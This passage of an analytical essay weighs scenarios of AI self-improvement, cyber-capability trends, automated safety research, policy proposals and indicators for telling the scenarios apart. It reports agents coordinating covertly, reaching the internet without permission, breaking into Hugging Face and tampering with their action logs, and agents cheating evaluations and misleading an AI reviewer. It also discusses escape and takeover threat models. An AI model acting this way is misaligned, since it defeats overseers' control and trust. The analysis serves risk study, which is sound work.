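Slow factories would delay an army of robots, but they wouldn't delay a cyberattack, which needs only software and a network connection. The catastrophes that worry researchers include mass deaths, a lasting loss of control over AI, and a small group seizing power with its help. How likely each one is depends on which abilities an acceleration reaches as well as how fast it goes. On the evidence so far, the three pictures compare roughly like this:

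| | Weakening loop | Narrow acceleration | Broad acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| First serious danger | Cyberattack | Cyberattack, much sooner | Cyberattack, with biological and political dangers close behind |
| Warning for outsiders | The most, though today's pace already surprises testers | Months or less | Long if AI has to learn on the job, very short if it doesn't |
| Leader's advantage | A few months, as now | Large in software, smaller elsewhere | Possibly large in everything |
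| Safety work | Has the best chance of keeping up | Speeds up where good tests exist | Could speed up widely, if people can trust the AI doing it |

### Cyberattack is software work

A narrow acceleration would still be dangerous, because it could include hacking. An attacker looks for a flaw in a program, writes code to exploit it, and runs the code to see whether it works. This is close to ordinary programming, and the result is often as quick to check as a unit test. A laboratory can also train a model to do this on its own computers, using copies of real programs.

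The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested frontier models since 2023. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, put models' success rate on apprentice-level cyber tasks at 50%, up from just over 10% in early 2024. AISI also estimates a time horizon for cyber tasks, as METR does for software, but at an 80% success rate. In November 2025, it estimated that this horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate of the doubling time was 4.7 months, which works out to nearly sixfold growth a year instead of nearly threefold.

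AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, did much better than either trend predicted. AISI couldn't tell whether they marked a new, faster trend. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports a separate study by Lyptus Research, which found that offensive cyber capabilities have doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. AISI calculates a doubling time of 4.2 months for METR's software tasks, so cyber skill seems to be growing about as fast as programming skill.

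AISI's tasks are now too easy to measure the best models properly. The longest would take an expert 12 hours, only six take eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. It also limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Without this limit, models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon. AISI later found that raising such limits changes how fast the best models appear to improve, so the doubling time depends partly on the test. It also found cheating in all its cyber evaluations, which could make some scores too high.

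In December 2026, AISI published results from a harder test, a simulated company network called Zero Energy that had strong security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

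AISI had turned off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a badly configured router gave the models an easier start than AISI intended. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre therefore doesn't think the result proves that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. But it thinks the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

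### Dangers that need hands or trust

Chan and colleagues think cyberattack and defence might keep pace, because AI can speed up both. An AI that finds a flaw can often write the fix. But before installing the fix, a hospital may have to test it on the computers that run its scanners, find a time to switch them off, and get approval. The National Cyber Security Centre now advises organisations to deal with flaws within hours instead of days, which will be hard for many.

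Defence is at a greater disadvantage in biology. Chan and colleagues point out that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, transport it and give it to each patient.

An attacker would also need materials and laboratory skill, which limits the danger from a narrow acceleration. AISI found that non-experts using AI were almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for recreating a virus as those using only the internet, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. Carrying out such a plan is harder, and most beginners in the eight-week laboratory trial failed with or without AI. But in AISI's internal studies, some novices succeeded at hard laboratory tasks with AI help. The biological danger can therefore grow without a broad acceleration,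 but a broad one would make it grow much faster.

Seizing power in a country usually means winning the cooperation of officials and soldiers over months or years. AI systems are already very persuasive in short conversations, but they would get feedback much more slowly on holding a conspiracy together than on asking for a donation. A broad acceleration could make seizing power easier, either by making AI good at long dealings with people or by letting it do so much of the government's work that a leader would need fewer people to cooperate.

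Losing control of an AI is partly a cybersecurity problem, because the barriers that contain it are mostly software. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents were supposed to be working separately on cybersecurity tests. They coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They also tried to tamper with the records of their actions. None of this required skill at medicine or politics. But an escaped AI might need much broader abilities to survive for long, since it would have to keep finding computers to run on while people tried to shut it down.

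### Why a fast loop favours danger

Ord argues that self-improvement would probably speed up the processes that create risk more than those that reduce it. Models could improve much faster, but safety researchers, company managers and the public would still need time to understand each one.

Faster progress would also mean larger jumps between models. Suppose a company releases a model every three months and progress becomes ten times faster. Each release then brings two and a half years of progress at the old pace, so society can't learn from the problems of the nine or so models that would have come in between. The company could instead release models ten times as often, but then people would have only nine days to study each one before the next.

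The same speed-up would turn a rival's four-month delay into 40 months of progress at the old pace. Ord thinks this makes a winner-take-all outcome more likely. Leads are fairly short now. In July 2026, AISI found that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, were four to seven months behind the leading closed models on cyber tasks. The gap had been six to ten months for models from most of 2025. Rivals might also copy the leader faster as their own AI improved, which would limit the leader's advantage.

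In a narrow acceleration, the leader would still need factories to make physical weapons, but a large lead in software could be dangerous by itself. Chan and colleagues warn that a country might turn a modest lead into a decisive one in cyberspace, and that its rivals might attack first to prevent this.

Ord also worries that a single AI with goals its developers didn't intend could deliberately corrupt all its successors. That danger depends less on how fast AI improves than on how closely people check the AI's work. Even slow self-improvement would be dangerous if nobody checked how an untrustworthy model trained the next one.

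Outsiders may get little warning of any of this, because companies use their newest models internally before releasing them. Public tests can also become obsolete quickly. Zero Energy, a UK cybersecurity test, took five months to design, build and secure, and a model solved it the first time AISI used it, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). The UK's AI minister said that officials hadn't expected any model to pass until 2027, according to Metro Libre's *Dos modelos de OpenAI superan exigente prueba de seguridad informática*.

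A broad acceleration could give more warning than a narrow one if AI has to learn most jobs by doing them, since people in those industries would see it improving. If researchers instead found a method that let models learn any job quickly, a company might have a broadly superhuman system before many people outside the company knew about it.

### Automating safety research

Safety research might not fall behind if AI can do much of it. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested this on alignment research, which tries to make models behave as their developers intend. It covered ten known failures, including deception, agreeing with a user's false beliefs, power seeking, and obeying harmful requests disguised to get past a model's safeguards.

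For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 tried to train the bad behaviour out of a small open model. Each agent proposed a method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and received a score based on three to five benchmarks. It could then read the other agents' results and try again, for up to 48 hours. A method scored zero if it left even one benchmark unimproved, and was disqualified if it made the model clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

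The leading method for each of the ten failures also improved behaviour on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger too.

Chen and colleagues compared the agents with people by collecting 30 ideas from 28 researchers, who had worked in AI safety for an average of 2.5 years. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and the researchers had up to eight hours to develop each one. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average.

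Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison wasn't fair. The agents could learn from one result before trying again, but the researchers had to submit an idea without testing it. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 scores, so some of it was probably luck. For three of the seven failures, no human idea scored above zero without damaging the model's other abilities, so the agents had very little to beat. The experiment is better evidence that agents can search through methods cheaply, since an agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers received $150.

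A second experiment came closer to self-improvement. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. But Sonnet 5 had been trying to raise the early version's score on that audit, and the audit covers only those ten failures.

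Agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, they resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of a lucky score, but in eight they misled the AI reviewer that had to approve each method. Chen and colleagues reported no methods that came from cheating, but they note that the cheating agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection.

Some safety research is easy to check and some isn't. Agents can quickly reduce a failure that has good benchmarks, but nobody can write a benchmark for a failure they haven't thought of. Other failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, so each test would take days. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment will improve more slowly than capability, because feedback on capability is easier to get. A narrow acceleration could widen this gap, with models getting better at cyberattacks while the subtlest safety problems still needed slow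 human judgement.

### Rules for AI inside the laboratory

In September 2026, Chan and colleagues concluded that AI was on track to automate most AI research within a few years, and that preliminary evidence suggested this could cause an intelligence explosion. Chan's co-authors include the neural network pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. Like Cunningham and colleagues, they think the loop of AI improving AI is still too weak to cause an explosion but is getting stronger. They also accept that AI might become superhuman at cyberattacks and mathematics long before it becomes superhuman in general, which would give society more time to respond.

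They recommend that governments urgently do three things:

- **Find out what is happening inside AI companies.** Companies could report how much research AI does, how fast algorithms improve, and how they divide spending between staff, experiments and AI researchers. Independent evaluators could test systems before companies use them internally, or work inside the companies.
- **Develop ways to steer and slow the process.** Governments could set safety conditions for further development, limit how much capability may rise in a given period, and prepare to pause particular research in data centres. They could also negotiate international agreements and develop ways to verify them.
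- **Prepare for the effects.** This includes emergency plans, better medical defences against biological attacks, and legal limits on how governments themselves use AI.

Chan and colleagues want this work to start now because an intelligence explosion would move faster than normal lawmaking. They also warn that a government could abuse such powers, for example by slowing down every company except one it favours.

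Ord suggests similar restrictions, including monthly speed limits, compulsory pauses at certain levels of capability, and bans on some kinds of self-improvement. A speed limit would need a good measure of capability. An average over many abilities could rise only slightly while cyber skill jumped, and GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded on Zero Energy, while GPT-6 Astra always did.

Reed thinks the growing attention to AI use inside companies may be misplaced. He argues that if superintelligence needs wide deployment, governments should adopt quite different policies. He thinks Europe in particular could benefit from the data behind its long record of science and industry. He also suggests that AI companies might take over whole industries one by one to get such data. Governments would then have to decide when to allow these takeovers.

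Reed's conclusion is reasonable for dangers that require broad abilities. If an AI had to learn politics by practising it, a company couldn't secretly build a superhuman politician in a data centre. But the argument fails for cyberattacks, because a laboratory can copy the software it wants a model to practise on. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking part in an internal test. Rules on internal use would therefore still matter in a narrow acceleration, even if he is right about everything else.

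Other priorities depend more on which picture is right. If the loop weakens, progress will depend mainly on chips, money and staff, so governments could influence the pace by regulating large data centres. A narrow acceleration would make it urgent to replace old, insecure software and give defenders access to strong models before attackers have them. For a broad acceleration, governments would also need international agreements and limits on who can command a huge AI workforce, both in place before it began.

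## Measurements that would tell the pictures apart

Governments could choose among these priorities with more confidence if they knew which picture was coming true. The three pictures predict different readings for at least seven things that somebody could measure:

| Indicator | Weakening loop | Narrow acceleration | Broad acceleration | Latest reading | Main confounder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
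| Capability growth after subtracting compute growth | Steady or falling | Rises on easily checked tasks | Rises on most tasks | Overall growth about doubled at Anthropic since October 2025, with no faster growth in training compute | Tuning models to the benchmarks |
| Gain in research effort per ECI point | Stays below about 15% | Above 15% | Above 15% | About 9%, from staff estimates | People misjudge their own productivity |
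| Generation time | Little change | Shortens | Shortens | Unknown, though Anthropic finished three models between July and October 2026 | Training runs can overlap |
| Longest research task AI finishes without help | Grows slowly | Grows fast | Grows fast | About 15 minutes at OpenAI, at 80% success | People may hand over harder tasks as models improve |
| Growth outside software relative to growth inside it | Roughly level | Falls | Roughly level or rising | Roughly level for computer use in 2025 | Companies choose what to train |
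| Performance on tasks never trained for | Improves slowly | Improves slowly | Improves fast | From 0.5% to 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 in six months | Practice on similar tasks |
| Real-world data needed to learn a new job | Stays high | Stays high | Falls, or companies collect far more of it | No public measurement | Buying data may just be the quickest route |

The top four rows are mainly about whether the loop accelerates, and the bottom three are about how far the gains spread. Research uplift and generation time could both look explosive even if the acceleration were narrow, so neither can show that a broad acceleration has begun.

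### What is left after compute

Epoch AI found that the best score on its Capabilities Index rose by about 15 points a year after April 2024, nearly twice as fast as before. Using data up to September 2026, it estimates that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. Between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the top score rose from 150 to 167, or about 16 points a year. So the leading public models began improving faster in 2024 and have improved at a fairly steady rate since.

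That one speed-up coincided with the arrival of reasoning models. Epoch AI looked for an acceleration in four measures of capability and found it in three. The best fit was two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all the others. Reasoning models started higher and then improved two to three times as fast. The fourth measure, based on a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems called WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration, which is some evidence against the view that skill at AI research will accelerate first. Companies also began using more inference compute and more reinforcement learning in the same few months, so we can't tell from the data which change mattered most.

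Someone who looks only at scores might mistake the effect of faster growth in compute for self-improvement. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. At 4.5 points per doubling, fourfold growth accounts for 9 of the 15 points a year, which leaves 6 for better algorithms, better data and everything else. If compute started growing eightfold a year, scores would rise by 19.5 points a year, 30% faster than before, but the acceleration would come entirely from the added compute, and the other sources would still contribute 6 points.

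Outsiders can't do this subtraction properly for recent models, because companies have published very little about training compute since 2024. For example, Claude Mythos Preview scored far above the earlier trend, but *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* cites leaked information that it belonged to a new tier of models larger than Opus. If extra training compute caused the jump, later models should have fallen back to a slower pace.

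METR avoided this problem because it had access to Anthropic's internal data. According to thezvi, someone looking only at the public models could still argue that Mythos Preview was a one-time jump and that the underlying pace hadn't changed. That argument is much harder to make with the newer internal models included, because they continued the faster trend. METR's assessment is the best available reading of the first indicator, though it covers only one company and uses Anthropic's own version of the index.

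### Horizons too long to measure

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, put the doubling time of the 50% horizon at 89 days since 2024, compared with about six and a half months for the whole period since 2019. In March, METR corrected its method, lowering its horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20%. Later estimates of the doubling time from AISI, Anthropic and the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, are all close to four months, although AISI's is for the 80% horizon. Horizons grow 17-fold a year if they double every 89 days and eightfold if they double every four months.

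The four-month doubling time fits the index well. By Epoch AI's rule of thumb, five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the time horizon, so 15 points a year means three doublings a year, or one every four months. A straight line on the index therefore corresponds to a constant doubling time. If progress accelerated further, the line would bend upwards and the doubling time would shrink.

Even a shorter doubling time might be temporary. A commenter on the forum post *METR Time Horizons* thinks the 80% horizons stagnated after GPT-4, rose quickly while companies scaled up reinforcement learning, and returned to their earlier slope after OpenAI's o3. A company can expand one kind of training very fast while that training uses little compute, but not once it takes up a large part of the budget. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, didn't settle the question. In *Are the last 3 months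 the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd found it slightly above the trend at 50% success, though within the margin of error, and about on trend at 80%.

METR now says that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. To locate a model's 50% horizon, METR needs tasks long enough that the model fails about half of them. If the model solves most of the longest tasks, its horizon lies beyond them, and the estimate depends on a few failures and on the shape of the curve METR fits. Longer tasks are expensive to add because a skilled person may have to spend days on each one to establish how long it takes.

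The estimates were already imprecise in late 2025. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives a record 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for that model, with an upper limit of more than 20 hours, which METR attributed to limited data. At 80% success the horizon was only 27 minutes, about the same as for older models.

### More automation at the same pace

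The futurist Ramez Naam made the best-known sceptical case in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* (September 2026). He accepts that AI now does a great deal of AI research, but he sees no sign that this has sped up progress. If AI doubles a laboratory's research effort and the models still improve at the old rate, each improvement must have become about twice as hard to find, as we would expect if the self-improvement loop were weakening.

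Naam's most striking evidence is a chart of OpenAI's internal research tasks, grouped by how long each would take a person. On tasks of under 15 minutes, OpenAI's models succeeded without human help 86% of the time. He estimates that the models' 80% horizon, the task length at which they succeed 80% of the time, was about 15 minutes over the first seven months of 2026, and that July was no better than the average.

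OpenAI's figure is far below what the benchmarks suggest. By the five-point rule, GPT-5.6 Sol should have an 80% horizon of about 4 hours, which is 16 times OpenAI's figure, and GPT-6 Astra should have one of about 11 hours, which is 44 times. *AI 2027* had also expected about 11 hours by July 2026. Naam admits that the tasks differ, but thinks that such a large gap needs further explanation.

Some of the difference may come from who chooses the tasks. METR gives every model the same collection, while OpenAI's researchers decide what to delegate. As models improve, researchers probably give them vaguer and more difficult work, even if it would take a person the same time. The success rate could then stay flat while the models got better. Counting only successes "without human help" is also a strict standard, and OpenAI's overall success rates generally rose over those months.

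Naam also calculates that the loop is 5 to 10 times too weak to sustain itself. In Cunningham and colleagues' calibration, the shortfall is less than a factor of two, but it grows to about fivefold, the bottom of Naam's range, if labour has only a third of the weight in research effort. Most of the difference could therefore come from the weight given to compute.

The best reply to Naam is METR's November estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. METR's staff hadn't expected this. According to thezvi, Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. The estimate also helps explain the OpenAI chart, since Anthropic's research sped up while AI worked mainly as an assistant rather than finishing tasks alone.

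Better research also takes time to raise the scores, because someone has to train the next model first. Claude began leading a large share of Anthropic's research only during 2026, so much of that change came too late to affect the models Naam could see in September.

This reply weakens Naam's claim about the pace more than his claim about the strength of the loop. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* describes a later analysis by Luis Garicano and Alex Imas. They accept that progress has accelerated, but find that each unit of it costs more research money than the last, and conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. If so, the acceleration would end when the spending stopped growing.

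The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel disagrees. He compares AI research to mathematics, where models that couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023 were tackling famous open problems three years later. In both fields, he argues, a persistent and capable system can find a huge number of results that people could have found but hadn't. Mathematics is an unusually favourable case because proofs are easy to check, but his comparison shows that slow early progress is a poor reason to expect slow progress later.

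### Uplift and generation time

In their note for METR, Whitfill and Cunningham call the link from more capable models to faster algorithmic progress the most uncertain part of the loop. Surveys are the main source of figures for this link. In the survey of technical workers that METR (2026) published in May, respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they expected 2.5 by March 2027. If the index rises by about 15 points a year, the gain between 2025 and 2026 works out to roughly 3% per point, and the expected gain over the following year to about 1.5%. Both are far below the 15% threshold.

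Not all of these people were AI researchers, and the value of someone's work isn't the same as research effort. METR's own staff gave the lowest answers of any group in the survey, possibly because they knew about earlier studies in which people overestimated how much AI helped them.

Anthropic's informal polls are weak evidence, but they suggest the opposite. Taken at face value, they show uplift doubling between Claude Mythos 5 and the newest internal model. By simple arithmetic, that doubling would exceed the threshold if the two models were less than about four and a half points apart, though labour is only part of research effort.

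Randomised trials should be more reliable, but they have become harder to run. METR (2026) repeated the 2025 trial in which AI had slowed developers down, using late-2025 models. Developers from the original study now took 18% less time with AI (range 38% less to 9% more), and newly recruited developers took 4% less (range 15% less to 9% more). Both ranges include zero effect. The larger problem is selection, because developers may avoid a study that sometimes forbids AI, or hold back the tasks where AI helps them most. METR thinks the speed-up for these missing developers and tasks could be much higher.

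Counting code has the same problem. A comment on a post by Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, gives an example in which researchers spend half their time on work other than coding, and every result still needs the same amount of code. Even infinitely fast coding would then at most double the amount of code they produce. So Anthropic's eightfold increase must mean that researchers produce more code for each result, that AI has sped up the rest of their work, or both, and the total doesn't show which.

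Generation time should be easier to measure, because a laboratory knows when each model finished training. METR's report gave rough dates for three unreleased Anthropic models. According to The Indian Express, one finished training in July 2026, one in August or September, and one in September or October. That looks like a new model every month or two, but the runs may have overlapped, and one model may be a version of another with further post-training. Generation time also depends on when each model started helping with research, and no laboratory has published those dates.

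### Telling a limit from a choice

A field can lag behind software because progress there is harder or because companies haven't put much effort into it. Suppose the time horizon for legal work doubles every eight months and the one for software every four. If a company then buys thousands of legal training tasks and the legal horizon starts doubling every four months, the lag came mostly from the company's priorities. If the doubling time hardly changes, something else is slowing progress, such as the years it takes to learn how a court will rule. Growth rates outside software would therefore be much easier to interpret alongside figures for what companies spend on training in each field.

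That comparison still can't show whether gains carry over by themselves. Testing that requires tasks that nobody has trained for. An independent tester would have to keep the tasks secret, replace them after each use, and choose work that no company is trying to sell. The tester would also need to know roughly what was in the training data. ARC-AGI-3 meets the secrecy condition better than the training-data condition.

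Reed's argument suggests another test. If AI has to learn most jobs by doing them, models should get good at a job only after companies have used AI in it and collected the results, so they would improve at jobs in the order companies deploy them. If researchers instead find a general way to learn, models should start doing well in workplaces that have never shared any data. Developers could count how many real cases, such as insurance claims, each new model needs to handle before it reaches a fixed standard, but nobody publishes this count. If it fell from model to model, that would be some of the clearest evidence for a broad acceleration.

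### Experiments and records that would help

Ho and Whitfill think existing data have little more to offer, and that controlled experiments would now teach more than further statistics or theory. Besides giving research teams random compute budgets, they propose two other kinds:

- **Separating algorithms from data.** Researchers would train models while controlling both, to find out which gains came from better data. If most of them did, a software explosion would look less likely, though AI might also be good at improving data.
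- **Testing ideas at several scales.** If methods that work in small training runs usually work in large ones, a shortage of compute matters less.

The second experiment is most useful at the largest scale, which only a frontier company can afford. Ho and Whitfill don't expect experiments to settle the debate, because the models used to interpret the results may also be wrong. It would be cheaper to check whether past advances came mostly from the laboratories with the most compute or from the same few researchers wherever they worked.

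Cunningham and colleagues want laboratories to publish more data, including the training compute of recent models, staff numbers by role and seniority, total research spending, and how much compute goes to experiments and to AI researchers. With these figures, outsiders could estimate the return to research much more accurately. Cunningham and colleagues also want trials that measure how much a more capable model improves productivity, because existing trials mostly compare using AI with not using it.

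They suggest asking managers at laboratories that won't randomise researchers' budgets how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice both. Suppose a manager answers 1.2 times, 1.3 times and 2 times. If the effects of the two inputs multiplied, doubling both would give 1.2 × 1.3, or about 1.6. The answer of 2 times means that extra researchers help much more when they also have extra compute, so adding many AI researchers without adding chips would help less. These answers would still be guesses, and they would be about a doubling rather than a thousandfold increase.

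In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics, several of which address what surveys miss. Software could record how researchers spend their time. Trials could compare people alone, AI alone and the two together, and if AI alone did best, people would no longer be adding much to that task. Companies could also report results separately for safety teams and for teams that make models more capable, to find out whether one group is speeding up more than the other.

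Some of these figures are commercially sensitive, which is one reason Anthropic gave for redacting METR's report. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies report them to governments in confidence, possibly to be published as industry totals. Totals would protect individual companies but could hide one company pulling ahead of the others.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) objects that the metrics lag behind events and have no threshold for action. This is fair, although a measurement can be useful before people agree on a threshold. Anthropic already has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its safety policy, and Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks the company has crossed it. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic has promised a report on where the company stands, according to ETV Bharat.

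The most direct evidence would come from an experiment comparing the same researchers working with and without AI. The Decoder reports that METR thinks this would be extremely informative but hard to organise. A laboratory competing with others has little reason to deny its researchers its best tools.

### What the forecasts count as success

Forecasts of recursive self-improvement seem to disagree enormously, partly because they are about different events:

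| Forecast | What has to happen | Probability or date |
|---|---|---|
| Jack Clark, May 2026 | An AI system could build its own successor without people | 60% by the end of 2028 |
| *AI 2027*, from the AI Futures Project | AI completes 80% of coding tasks that take a person about 11 hours | July 2026 |
| METR's pilot study, August 2025 | "Effective compute" grows three times as fast | By 2029, 20% (experts) or 8% (superforecasters) |
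| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | AI outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation | If it happens before 2100, 2050 (experts) or 2047 (superforecasters) |

Clark's forecast is about autonomy, so it could come true without any acceleration. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) is about the speed of progress, whether people or AI systems do the work. It describes a hypothetical panel of experts who would judge models partly by their economic value, so a rise in benchmark scores that was worth little to anyone might not count as progress.

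The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) has by far the broadest requirement. The median expert gave an 80% chance that AI would meet it before 2100. A narrow acceleration could prove Clark right by 2028 and still leave this milestone decades away, since slow progress in a single occupation would be enough to delay it. The institute thinks recent benchmark results show that its median expert substantially underestimates progress.

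Whether AI progress looks ahead of or behind *AI 2027* can depend on the measure. Judging by how long a task AI can finish alone, Naam reads OpenAI's tasks as showing that the scenario expected far too much by the summer of 2026. Judging by how fast a company with AI assistants improves its models, thezvi reads METR's report as showing that Anthropic's speed-up is several months ahead of the scenario.

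Extrapolations have a similar weakness. Benjamin Todd, whom thezvi quotes, extrapolates from Anthropic's automation figures that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly do nearly all of it by the end of that year. His projection assumes that the remaining work is no harder to hand over than the work Claude has already taken on. *METR Time Horizons* guessed that models would need horizons of about six months, which it expected in early 2028, before they could roughly double the speed of AI companies' research. METR's estimate of the speedup at Anthropic was already close to twofold in October 2026, when METR's tasks could measure horizons only up to about 16 hours.
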